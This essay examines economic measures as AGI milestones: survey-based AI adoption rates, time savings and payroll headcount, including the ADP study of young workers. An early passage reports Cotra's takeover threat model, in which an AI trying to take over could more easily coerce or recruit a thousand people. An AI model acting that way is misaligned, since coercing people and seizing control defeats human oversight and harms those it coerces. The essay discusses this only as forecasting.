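Her argument concerns one industry with unusually strong reasons to automate. Hospitals or schools could automate much later, so her argument doesn't show that national employment or productivity figures are fair tests of what an AI system can do.

Even within that industry, the delay could be long. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance within 20. His doubts come from watching robots such as the small delivery robots he had written about six years earlier, which worked well and seemed about to be everywhere but still aren't widespread. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week is not economically viable, however well it moves. Chip factories also depend on workers who know which settings a particular machine needs and have never written them down. Cotra replies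 that companies would profit from training AI on such knowledge, and that more intelligent systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

She admits that the milestone would be hard to date, because there would probably be an ambiguous period when AIs and robots did most of the work and nobody knew how replaceable the remaining people were. In the debate with Lee, she therefore suggests tracking the number of people the AI population still needs, which she guesses is now tens of millions. The difference between a million and a thousand matters to her because an AI trying to take over could more easily coerce or recruit a thousand people.

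Payroll records count the people in a sector but don't measure how much its output depends on them. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three stages by what would happen to a sector's output if all the people were removed. At *adequacy*, the sector would still produce at least some output. At *parity*, removing the people would reduce output less than removing the AIs. At *supremacy*, output would rise without the people. Farming has not reached adequacy, because removing the people today would eliminate all output even though machines do most of the heavy work.

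Suppose automation cuts a mine's staff from 1,000 to 50, but every machine would soon stop without repairs by those 50 people. Headcount has fallen by 95%, yet the mine has not reached adequacy. Another mine might have reached adequacy, because its machines could run at half speed without people, and still keep all 1,000 workers under a union agreement. The only direct test is to remove the people, but Cotra points out that no one would bother to hand research over to AIs that were barely adequate at it.

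### Hard cases

Suppose a law bans AI from professions that account for 20% of all pay, and AI does 60% of the remaining work. AI then does 48% of all work by value (0.6 × 80%), just short of "most". That figure is right as a measure of how far the economy has changed, since the protected professions haven't, but too low as a measure of what AI can do.

Leaving the banned professions out of the total raises AI's share to 60%, but it also lets legislators change the result. If they banned AI from another 20% of all work, all of it still done by people, AI would be doing 48 of the remaining 60 percentage points. Its share would rise to 80% without any improvement in AI.

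In a recession, AI adoption can rise as headcount falls, just as it would if AI were replacing workers, because firms short of money dismiss staff and look for cheaper ways to work. Requiring both signs before declaring a milestone therefore doesn't rule out a recession as the cause. Companies' public explanations don't help much either. Narayanan said in his keynote that he and Kapoor looked at layoffs of software engineers that companies had attributed to AI, and that in every case the company was under financial pressure.

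Laboratories sometimes keep their best models private. For example, according to djbinder, Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models. Other firms can't adopt a private model, so adoption and employment figures won't reflect what it can do. This is a serious flaw if those figures are meant to serve as a warning. Kapoor, Narayanan and the *AI 2027* team agree that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. They want AI companies to publish evaluation results and capability trends quickly, which would provide evidence of progress that doesn't yet appear in economic data.

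*A weak tool can spread widely.* Narayanan's slides cite a study in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The estimated gain in labor productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply that AI raised output by about 25% in the hours when people used it (0.125 ÷ 0.5 and 0.875 ÷ 3.5). AI would therefore have met a 40% adoption milestone with almost no effect on the economy. Narayanan says the internet similarly now mediates most knowledge work but had small effects on productivity. High adoption shows that a tool is cheap and of some use to many people, but not that it can do their jobs.

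### Mathematics and unemployment in late 2026

The gap between ability and economic effect is unusually wide at the end of 2026. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven unsolved problems and offered $1 million for each. Only one had been solved by the start of 2026, according to *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026). Since then AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and proved the Riemann hypothesis. The Navier–Stokes solution took 88 hours, according to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). US unemployment was 4.0% in November, the month of the Riemann proof.

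Some people had named such a result in advance as the sign to watch for. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even his most skeptical colleagues would have agreed that it would be time to panic when AI solved one of the Clay problems. He is impatient with people who pick a new sign each time AI reaches the last one. Patel had defended some of these changes in 2025. He wrote that if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It couldn't, so he concluded that his test had been too easy.

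Kapoor and Narayanan can say they predicted this pattern. In an interview quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026), Narayanan said that AI will do any task people can specify precisely, while people's jobs will come to consist of work that can't be specified that way. A conjecture is about as precisely specified as a task can be. Narayanan agrees that AGI is here in one sense, because the economic potential already exists, but he expects society to need a couple of decades to realize it.

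They were less successful at predicting what AI could do. In the keynote, given before the autumn's proofs, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections between fields that mark great discoveries, apart from a few possible exceptions in narrow areas. By November, Patel was describing AI's mathematical results as this kind of discovery, made on a large scale. Stable employment doesn't show that the forecast about creativity was right.

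The economist Joshua Gans draws the opposite lesson from the proofs. In *OpenAI drops a bomb on maths* (2026), he calls mathematicians the first significant group to feel AI's disruption and expects nearly every knowledge worker to face it over the next year or so. But computers can check proofs automatically, and most work can't be checked that way. Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, does not think present models can do most jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Clay problems but can't be his video editor. His forecast depends on AI research being like mathematics in having many results that a computer can score. If he is right, unemployment could stay near 4% until shortly before AI overtakes people in every field.

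Unemployment is also too coarse a measure to show what has happened in mathematics. The US labor force is about 170 million people, so the rate rises by 0.1 percentage points only when roughly 170,000 more people are out of work, far more than the number who work as research mathematicians. Signs within the profession are ambiguous too. 凤凰网's *AI抢走了数学家的快乐，经济学家却松了口气* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg Economics article, reports that Dartmouth College has paused admissions to its mathematics PhD for 2027–28 but gave a departmental review as the reason.

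The 4.0% unemployment rate barely helps in choosing between two explanations of AI's economic impact so far. One is that AI is strong where computers can check its work and weak elsewhere. The other is that it could do most jobs but that regulation, liability and old habits hold it back. Suppose unemployment near 4% has a 90% chance under the first explanation and an 80% chance under the second. Someone who started out thinking them equally likely should now give the first a probability of 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%, up from 50%. The rate is stronger evidence against a third possibility, that AI able to do most jobs has been cheaply available for a year or more and spreads fast. If 4% unemployment had only a 10% chance in that case, the same calculation would make the first explanation nine times as likely as the third. Even that may overstate the evidence, since displaced workers can find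 other jobs.

The economist Noah Smith, writing in Noahpinion, thinks AGI "is certainly here", yet he sees ordinary employment and decent but unremarkable productivity growth. Some writers blame bottlenecks. Smith considers an alternative from the AI researcher François Chollet, who has suggested that intelligence itself has diminishing returns, so that a much smarter system would be only slightly better at many tasks. Economic effects could then stay modest even after firms had removed every bottleneck. Smith still expects large gains from AI's other advantages, such as the ability to run many copies at once.

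One way to separate these explanations would be to put a model in Patel's video-editing job for three months, with full access to his files and someone to answer for its mistakes. If it still failed, the likely cause would be the model itself rather than barriers to using it. More months of low unemployment would do little to show which explanation is right.

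## Adoption rates: what it means for a firm to use AI

Unlike an unemployment rate, an adoption rate concerns AI directly, but recent estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, as Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) note in *Firm Data on AI*. At the end of 2025, one US survey found that about 18% of firms used AI, a second that 41% of workers did, and a third that 78% of the labor force worked at firms that did. Allen (2026) rates all three surveys as high-quality in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note. The consulting firm McKinsey reported nearly 90% in 2026. At the other extreme, Indeed Hiring Lab found that almost 6% of firms had posted a job that mentioned AI by the end of 2025.

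### Who answers and what counts

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) is by far the largest of the surveys. Its sample of about 1.2 million businesses covers every industry except farming and includes only businesses with employees. The Bureau splits the sample into six panels and surveys a different one every two weeks, so each business gets the questionnaire about once every 12 weeks. Only about 10% replied in the winter of 2025–26, or roughly 117,000 businesses, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). If firms that use AI are either more or less willing than others to answer questions about it, the estimated adoption rate will be off by an unknown amount.

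The Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) polls workers instead of firms. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run it online each quarter, and 5,000 to 6,000 adults usually answer its questions on generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. The main question is "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" It doesn't specify a period, so someone who last used a chatbot for work in the spring can truthfully say yes in the autumn.

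In November 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU) asked executives which of seven listed technologies their firms used. It received 1,032 responses. The list included large language models, but also robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning. A warehouse that used robots but no large language models would therefore count as an adopter.

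The Ramp AI Index uses payment records from Ramp, which handles business spending. It counts a customer as an adopter in any month in which that customer pays for an AI product or service, so it doesn't depend on anyone remembering what they used or deciding what "AI" means. But it misses free tools and AI features inside other software, as FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out. The same post describes the adoption rate as more than half of "all businesses", which is too broad, since the index covers only businesses in Ramp's transaction data.

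McKinsey's figure is global rather than specific to the US. According to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), it comes from 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, and McKinsey weighted their answers by each country's contribution to world GDP. Of these respondents, 36% worked at organizations with revenue above $1 billion. Respondents reported whether their organization regularly used AI in at least one business function, so a multinational whose marketing department writes copy with a chatbot would count as using AI.

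| Measure | Who or what it counts | What counts as use | Period | Latest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | US firms with employees, each counted once | AI in any business function | Last two weeks | 25.0% (two weeks to 1 November 2026) | Kent Applied |
| RPS | Employed US adults aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI for their job | No limit | 45% (May 2026) | Equitable Growth |
| SBU | US firms, weighted by employment | Any of seven technologies | Current use | 78% (November 2025) | Allen |
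| Ramp AI Index | US businesses in Ramp's data | A payment for an AI product or service | One month | 55.9% (September 2026) | Benaich |
| McKinsey | Respondents in 97 countries, weighted by GDP | Regular use in at least one function | Current use | Nearly 90% (May to June 2026) | Benaich |

### Counting firms or counting their staff

Employment weighting counts each firm in proportion to its staff, and it makes a large difference because US firms are so unequal in size. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of firms and 56.2% of employment, according to the figures that Allen gives. Firms with fewer than 50 make up 95% of firms and only 26.6% of employment. Suppose that 40% of the large firms use AI, 30% of the medium-sized ones and 22% of the small ones, which is close to what BTOS found in October 2026. Then:

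Share of firms = (0.9% × 40%) + (4.1% × 30%) + (95% × 22%) = 22.5%

Share of employment = (56.2% × 40%) + (17.3% × 30%) + (26.6% × 22%) = 33.5%

Both lines are based on the same firms and answers. The second figure is the share of people who work at a firm that uses AI, including people who never use it themselves.

An unweighted adoption rate barely changes when large employers adopt AI. If every firm with 250 or more employees adopted it, the share of firms using AI in this example would rise by half a percentage point, less than the usual variation from one survey to the next. The share of employment at firms using AI would rise by 34 points. The unweighted rate depends much more on the smallest firms. About 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, so if every larger firm used AI and none of these did, the rate would be 43%, still short of a milestone of "half of all firms". A milestone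 about work or jobs therefore needs to weight firms by employment.

The gap between the share of firms using AI and the employment-weighted share predates today's chatbots. McElheran, Li and colleagues found in *AI Adoption in America* that fewer than 6% of the 850,000 firms in a 2018 survey used any of five AI-related technologies. Weighted by employment, the rate was just over 18%.

But weighting explains only part of the current gap between BTOS and the SBU. According to Bonney and colleagues, BTOS found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function from November 2025 to January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. In November 2025, the SBU's weighted figure was 78%, and its unweighted figure was 69.4% of sampled firms.

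The SBU sample does lean toward larger employers. Firms with 250 or more employees supplied 27.4% of the responses, and firms with fewer than 50 supplied 38.2%. But applying the rates from the example above to that mix gives only about 30%:

(27.4% × 40%) + (34.4% × 30%) + (38.2% × 22%) = 29.7%

John Haltiwanger, an economist who worked on the Census study, thinks industry accounts for much of the rest. In an interview for the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026), he said that BTOS also gives rates of 50% to 70% for larger firms in sectors that use AI heavily. He said its numbers were very similar to those of the Federal Reserve surveys when the mix of firm sizes and industries was similar. One of those surveys, of chief financial officers, had found 58%.

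The mix of firms probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since more than a third of the SBU's responses came from firms with fewer than 50 employees. If it did, the 78% would describe a selected group of firms and not the US labor force. Allen treats the 78% as a good upper bound on the share of workers with access to AI tools at work.

Reported adoption rates may also depend on who answers the survey. Executives probably know more about their firm's use of AI than whoever fills in a Census form, and in late 2025 about 10% to 11% of BTOS respondents said they did not know whether their firm used it. But Allen also suggests that senior leaders may feel pressure to say yes, because using AI now signals efficiency. A few years ago, when companies worried about the security of AI tools, leaders may have felt pressure to say no.

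### What the question leaves out

US workers were more likely than European workers to use AI, yet US firms appeared less likely to use it than European firms. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick et al., St. Louis Fed, 2026) traces most of this discrepancy to the wording of survey questions. Until late 2025, the US survey, BTOS, asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". The main European survey instead lists eight AI technologies and asks whether the firm uses any of them for any purpose.

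Production is one of the less common purposes. Among firms in the European Union that use AI, 21% use it in production, 35% in marketing and sales, and 31% in organizing the business. A furniture maker that used AI only to write advertisements could correctly have answered no to the US question and yes to the European one. Across Europe, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production.

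In early 2025, 7% of US firms reported using AI in production. Bick and his co-authors applied the European relationship to that figure and estimated that about 34% of US firms used AI for some purpose. The estimate could be tested in November 2025, when the Census Bureau changed its question to cover "any of its business functions". The reported rate rose from about 10% to 17%.

The jump confirms that the old wording missed a lot of use, but it was much smaller than the European pattern implied. By October 2025 the old rate had reached 10%, and the same method predicts 45.4% from that. Leaving firms with fewer than ten employees out of BTOS, as the European survey does, changes little. A better explanation may be that the European survey lists specific technologies. A manager who doesn't think of the firm's speech recognition software as AI may say yes after seeing it named. Two supplements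 to BTOS with more detailed questions also found higher rates.

Some US firms may also have read the old question broadly. A consultancy that drafts a report with AI is using it to produce a service, whereas the line between production and office work is clearer in a factory. This explanation fits Allen's figures, which show that the rate rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing when the question changed.

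The newer data don't fully support the conclusion of Bick and his co-authors that the apparent gap between firms and workers was mostly an illusion. If 41% of workers use AI for their jobs, as the RPS found, then the share of workers at firms where somebody uses it must be at least 41%, and should be well above that because some of their colleagues don't use it. Yet the weighted BTOS rate was 32%. The supplement also asked firms whether their workers used AI for tasks, and the weighted share that said yes was 41%, which would match the RPS only if everyone at those firms used it. The two surveys don't cover exactly the same people, since RPS respondents can include government employees and the self-employed. Even so, many firms probably don't know that their staff use AI, or don't think it counts.

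### The Census series from 2023 to 2026

BTOS is the natural choice for a milestone because it is large, nationally representative and published every two weeks. When the survey first included a question about AI in September 2023, 3.7% of businesses said they used it (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). Businesses also report whether they expect to use AI within six months, and their answers have been fairly accurate. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% expected to use it (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). Six months after those surveys, from June to early November, the actual rate ranged from 20.6% to 25.0%. The forecasts would therefore give six months' notice of a rise in adoption.

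But the series has already misled people once. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". Using BTOS data, it showed the rate for firms with 250 or more employees peaking at around 14% in July, then slipping to about 12%. Willison revisited the chart with new data a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

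Only about 440 of the roughly 20,000 responses to each survey (2.2%) come from large firms. If those responses were a random sample and the true rate were 13%, a single survey could easily show anything from 10% to 16%. The six-survey average that Willison used would still range from about 12% to 14%. Chance could account for much of the dip, though perhaps not all of it.

A government shutdown interrupted the survey that autumn, and the broader question replaced the old one when the survey resumed, so nobody can check what the old series would have shown next. Under the new question, the average for large firms rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. The 2025 chart did not mean that large companies were giving up on AI.

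The new question also made the earlier figures hard to use, because no single factor converts them to the new series. The change multiplied the rate by about 1.7 across all firms, but by about 2.6 in manufacturing, where the rate rose from roughly 4.7% to 12.2%.

According to BTOS, about 10% of US firms used AI in September 2025, up 3.9 points from a year earlier. At that pace, the rate would have reached 20% in the spring of 2028. Under the new question, it passed 20% in May 2026. If two people had bet in September 2025 on when the rate would reach 20%, the one who chose the earlier date would have won mainly because the Bureau reworded the question.

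In October 2026 the wording changed again, this time because President Trump's Executive Order 14434 replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government use. From 19 October, BTOS asked businesses whether they had used "Super Intelligence or SI", explaining that this was the new name for AI. The examples also changed from technologies, such as machine learning and voice recognition, to mostly uses, such as data analysis, marketing, coding and customer service.

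These two changes could have opposite effects. Some businesses may think ordinary software doesn't count as "Super Intelligence" and answer no. Others may recognize their own use of AI in the new examples and answer yes for the first time.

Kent Applied, a consultancy, keeps a running record of the survey in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The AI use rate was 24.6% in the last survey with the old wording, 24.2% in the first with the new wording, which the Bureau was due to publish on 5 November, and 25.0% in the next. The 0.4-point dip is little evidence that the new wording affected the results, since the rate fell by 1.4 points between two surveys early in 2026 without any change of wording.

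Comparing surveys 12 weeks apart, the time it takes to go through all six panels, gives steadier results. The 12-week rise in the rate was 2.4 points in the first survey with the new wording and 2.6 in the second, compared with 2.1 to 3.2 points in the four surveys before the change. So the new wording seems to have made little difference overall, although two surveys can't show whether two larger effects canceled out.

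The rate for health care and social assistance fell more sharply, from 27.6% to 24.6%, but it had risen 2.8 points in the previous survey. Kent Applied breaks the line in its chart where the wording changed, which is the safe approach.

The question behind a BTOS-based milestone would therefore have changed twice within a year. The first change improved the survey, but the second had nothing to do with measurement and was outside statisticians' control. Anyone who writes such a milestone should quote the exact question and say in advance what happens if it changes. For example, the parties could require an overlap period in which the Bureau asks each version to a random half of the sample, and agree that the milestone lapses if there is no overlap.

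### How much of the work

Even a perfect survey with a fixed question would show only whether firms use AI, not how much they use it. In the BTOS supplement, 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), while production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common. Among firms whose workers used generative AI for tasks, 85% said they used it for writing or editing, and about half for finding information. Of the firms using AI, 66% said it only helped people with their tasks, without replacing any tasks or creating new ones.

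Bonney and colleagues found firms whose workers used AI even though the firm had not adopted it in any business function, and firms that had adopted AI but whose workers did not use it for tasks. A small retailer, for example, might run an automatic customer service agent that no employee uses.

Workers' own accounts show a similar pattern. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) used the RPS to measure AI use task by task. They asked each respondent's occupation, then used a Labor Department database to find the ten most important tasks for that occupation. Respondents said which of those tasks they did and which AI regularly helped with. Nearly 14,000 workers took part between August 2025 and May 2026.

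Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary by the researchers, describes AI use as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But among the people who do a given task, the share using AI for it exceeds half for fewer than 3% of tasks and never exceeds 70%. For example, 87% of computer and information research scientists use AI somewhere in their work, but they don't all use it for the same tasks.

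Predictions of which jobs AI could help with were often wrong about who would use it. One common measure implied that 61% of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 16.8% did, perhaps because of privacy rules and the consequences of errors. Among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, 49% used it, about twice the predicted rate.

AI companies' records of how people use their products don't depend on anyone's memory, but they usually don't include the user's job. They therefore can't reliably show whose work the AI is helping with. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are classified as editing written materials or documents, but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which the Labor Department's database lists that task. Most people who edit text do so as part of something else, such as preparing a legal document. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with records from Anthropic,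 OpenAI and Microsoft, and no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4.

The adoption rate also depends on how often someone must use AI to count as a user. WICPA's *Rising AI adoption spurs workforce changes, new survey finds* (2026) reports a Gallup poll of 23,717 US employees in which half used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 28% at least a few times a week, and 13% daily. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) found that 30% of people who said they used AI at work hadn't done so in the past week.

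Hours are a better unit, because they add up across an economy. RPS respondents who used generative AI for work in the last week report how many days they used it and for how long, and the survey uses their answers to estimate the share of all work hours in which people used AI. It also estimates the time AI saved, which was 2.16% of all work hours in the first quarter of 2026, or about 52 minutes of a 40-hour week, up from 1.62% a year earlier (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*).

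Workers who use AI save more time than that average. In November 2025, 35% of workers had used it in the past week, and the saving across all workers was 2.0% of hours. If the users worked average hours, each of them saved about 5.7%, or a little over two hours of a 40-hour week. These figures are less reliable because workers have to guess how long a job would have taken without AI. Executives use AI rather little themselves, averaging 1.5 hours a week in a four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues.

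The Ramp index doesn't measure depth of use, since a company that spends $20 in a month counts the same as one that spends $2 million. Total spending would separate the two companies and may be more objective than people's guesses, but it depends on prices. If the price of using a model fell by 90% and customers used it five times as much, spending would halve. Allen suggests counting tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, but warns that a few activities such as software engineering could account for much of the total.

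Paying for AI services is also different from investing in changing how a firm works. In a survey of US executives, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, found that most firms using AI in effect rent it from outside providers and have invested little capital of their own. Adoption can spread quickly because a rented service is easy to start, but it is just as easy to cancel.

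### Why the rate can approach 100% while AI does little work

A firm answers yes if anyone in it uses AI for anything that counts. In a large firm this is a very low bar. If each employee has a probability *p* of using AI, independently of the others, then the probability that a firm with *n* employees has at least one user is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose that only 1% of workers use AI. A firm with five employees then has a 5% chance of having at least one user, a firm with 50 has a 39% chance, and a firm with 250 has a 92% chance. Large firms therefore have a higher adoption rate, even though their employees are no more likely to use AI. If each user spends 5% of their working hours using AI, workers use it for only 0.05% of all working hours, even among the 250-employee firms, where the adoption rate is 92%.

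The real numbers will differ because employees influence one another and respondents don't know about every user. But part of the higher rate among large firms must come from this arithmetic. It may also help explain why McKinsey's figure is so high, since more than a third of its respondents work at very large organizations and a firm counts as using AI if just one business function does.

Once nearly every firm reports using AI, the adoption rate no longer tracks growth in AI use. Suppose an economy has equal-sized firms, 95% of which use AI. In those firms, 40% of workers use it, each for 5% of their hours, so people use AI in 1.9% of all work hours (0.95 × 0.40 × 0.05). If the adoption rate is still 95% ten years later, but every worker in those firms uses AI for half their hours, the share of work hours rises 25-fold to 47.5%.

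A milestone based on hours would capture that growth, but it would fail if AI took over whole jobs, because the RPS calculates its shares among employed people. Suppose 40 of 100 workers use AI for half their hours, so AI assists in 20% of all hours. If AI then becomes able to do those 40 jobs alone and employers dismiss the workers, only the 60 people who never used AI remain, and the share of hours assisted by AI falls from 20% to zero. A survey of users would give the same result if everyone had stopped using AI, and only a count of jobs would show that 40 had gone.

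## Headcount: when AI that replaces work also reduces jobs

A count of jobs would register 40 dismissals that a survey of AI users misses, but only until those 40 people found other work. The count might even rise if AI made a product so cheap that firms needed more staff to meet demand. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), an analysis by the French Treasury (DG Trésor), describes two opposing effects. AI can replace workers whose tasks it automates, but it can also raise demand for workers by making them more productive. Headcount data show only the net result.

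### From tasks to total employment

A *task* is a piece of work, such as checking an invoice. A *job* is one person's position at one firm and usually combines many tasks. An *occupation*, such as bookkeeping, groups jobs with similar tasks, and *total employment* is the number of jobs across all occupations. AI can take over work at one level without reducing the count at the next. A bookkeeper whose software now checks the invoices may spend the time chasing late payments. If her firm dismisses her, another may hire her as a bookkeeper. If bookkeeping shrinks everywhere, students who would have become bookkeepers may become nurses.

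*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI. Of those who used chatbots, 85% said they put the time saved into other tasks in the same job. About 17% of users whose employers promoted chatbots had also taken on entirely new tasks, such as reviewing what the chatbot wrote, compared with about 8% of users whose employers did nothing to promote them.

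The effect on headcount also depends on which tasks AI takes over. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) draws on work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson. If a technology takes over the simple parts of a job, the remaining work demands more expertise, so pay may rise while employment falls. If it takes over the expert parts, more people can do the remaining work, so employment may rise while pay falls. A headcount threshold would then perversely record more progress toward AGI when AI did the easy work than when it did the hard work.

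### How demand changes the result

A simple model shows when more productive workers lead to fewer jobs. Suppose AI lets each worker in an occupation produce *A* times as much as before.

1. Firms need only 1/*A* as many workers to produce the same output.
2. If labor is their only cost, wages don't change and firms compete, the price also falls to 1/*A* of its old level.
3. Buyers respond by buying more. The elasticity of demand, *e*, measures how strongly they respond. If it is constant, the quantity sold rises by a factor of *A*ᵉ.
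4. The number of workers is the quantity divided by output per worker, so employment changes by a factor of *A*ᵉ ÷ *A*, or *A*ᵉ⁻¹.

Employment therefore falls if *e* is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. The table shows what happens to an occupation with 100 workers when each becomes 50% more productive (*A* = 1.5). In the last column, labor makes up only 40% of costs, and other costs per unit stay the same.

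| Elasticity of demand | Output (was 100) | Workers, if labor is the only cost | Workers, if labor is 40% of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 122 | 82 (−18%) | 72 (−28%) |
| 1 | 150 | 100 (no change) | 77 (−23%) |
| 2 | 225 | 150 (+50%) | 89 (−11%) |

The same improvement in AI can thus cut employment by 18% or raise it by 50%. Nobody can infer AI's capabilities from headcount without knowing the elasticity, and if the elasticity is close to 1, headcount will hardly change however good AI becomes.

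The last column shows how much the results depend on the assumption that prices fall in proportion. When labor is 40% of costs, a 50% gain in productivity lowers the price by only 13%, so the elasticity would have to be about 2.8 to keep all 100 people employed. Firms with little competition may not lower the price at all.

Elasticities also change over time. People who can afford few long-distance calls make many more when the price halves, but once they make most of the calls they want, further price cuts add few. An occupation can therefore grow for decades as its product gets cheaper, and then shrink. The model also covers only one occupation, so it omits the jobs created when customers who save money on one product spend it on others.

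For an AGI milestone, the formula's most serious omission is complete automation, because it assumes that every unit of output still takes some human work. If AI can do the whole job for less than a person's wage, firms will meet extra demand with more AI, and a high elasticity will no longer protect jobs. Employment could rise while AI makes workers two or three times as productive, then collapse once AI can do the job without them.

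### Telephone operators and bank tellers

Early in the twentieth century, operators connected telephone calls by hand, and the job was among the most common for young American women. Automatic exchanges let callers dial for themselves. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied the cities where AT&T introduced these exchanges between 1920 and 1940, and found that the number of young operators fell by at least half soon after a city switched over. Americans later made far more calls, but the increase created few operator jobs because local calls no longer needed an operator.

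The switch had little effect on total employment. Young women who reached working age afterward were about as likely to have a job as those before them, because secretarial and service work grew. But the existing operators were more likely to be out of work or in a lower-paid occupation ten years later.

Cash machines spread from the 1970s, but the number of bank tellers in the United States still rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. According to the economist James Bessen, an average urban branch employed about 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. But branches had become cheaper to run, and banks opened over 40% more of them in cities.

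Cash machines were only part of the reason teller jobs grew, since deregulation also let banks open branches in places where the law had kept them out. Teller jobs later fell as customers moved to online and mobile banking, which let them avoid the branch, and by 2023 only about 350,000 tellers were left. Anyone who had used teller jobs to date the automation of cash handling would have seen no sign of it for 30 years, then a steep fall that mostly reflected a different technology.

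### A gap among young workers

The most closely watched evidence on AI and US headcount comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payroll for employers of more than 26 million people. The study covers only full-time workers under 70 at firms that appeared in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which leaves 3.5 to 5 million people a month.

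Following the same firms throughout prevents a change in ADP's customers from being mistaken for a change in employment, but it leaves out firms that opened or closed. Compared with the US economy, the sample also has too many large firms, manufacturers and people in occupations exposed to AI, and too few shops and restaurants.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors took their main measure of exposure from an earlier study. In that study, GPT-4 rated how susceptible each task in the Labor Department's database of occupations was to automation by a language model. They used the ratings to sort occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed. Their other measure uses Anthropic's records of what people ask Claude to do, including whether Claude does a task for the user or helps the user do it. Neither measure shows whether a worker's own employer uses AI.

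Across all ages, they found no widespread displacement. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people who worked in the exposed occupations in November 2022, 89 did in June 2026. If those occupations had kept pace with the rest, there would have been 110. The shortfall is:

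1 − (89 ÷ 110) = 19%

The 19% gap reflects both an 11% fall in young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations and 10% growth in the less exposed ones, so it does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Without that growth, the gap would have been 11%. The more exposed occupations accounted for about 57% of employment in this age group, so the group's total employment fell by only about 2% (0.57 × −11% + 0.43 × 10%).

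Several details are consistent with AI being partly responsible. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. The decline among young workers is concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, and it doesn't appear where they mostly use Claude as a helper. It is also steepest in the states that use Claude most, where young people's employment in the most exposed group fell by about 19%. AI may affect young workers more because it has learned what textbooks and manuals contain, which is much of what a new graduate has to offer, but not what people learn on the job.

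Base pay hardly diverged, perhaps because wages adjust slowly or because AI takes over expert and simple tasks in proportions whose effects on pay cancel out. The pay data also exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in these occupations.

### What the authors concede

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. The biggest difficulty in isolating that effect is education. In a slightly different sample going back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed group fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation halved the difference to 9 points, which was only weakly significant. The researchers can't determine which figure is better. The control may remove a rival explanation, that the pandemic damaged recent graduates' education,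 but it may also remove part of AI's own effect if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.

Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT. Relative to the least exposed occupations, the most exposed gained about 13 points early in the pandemic and had lost that gain by late 2022. They are now about 17 points below their relative position in 2018 and 2019.

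National surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's payroll data. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed group fell behind the least exposed by 13.2 points in ADP's data but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, which could be due to chance. The two sources match closely in professional services, information and finance. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs for young people grew strongly in the national survey. Part of the difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its respondents, but some young people may have gone to employers outside ADP's sample.

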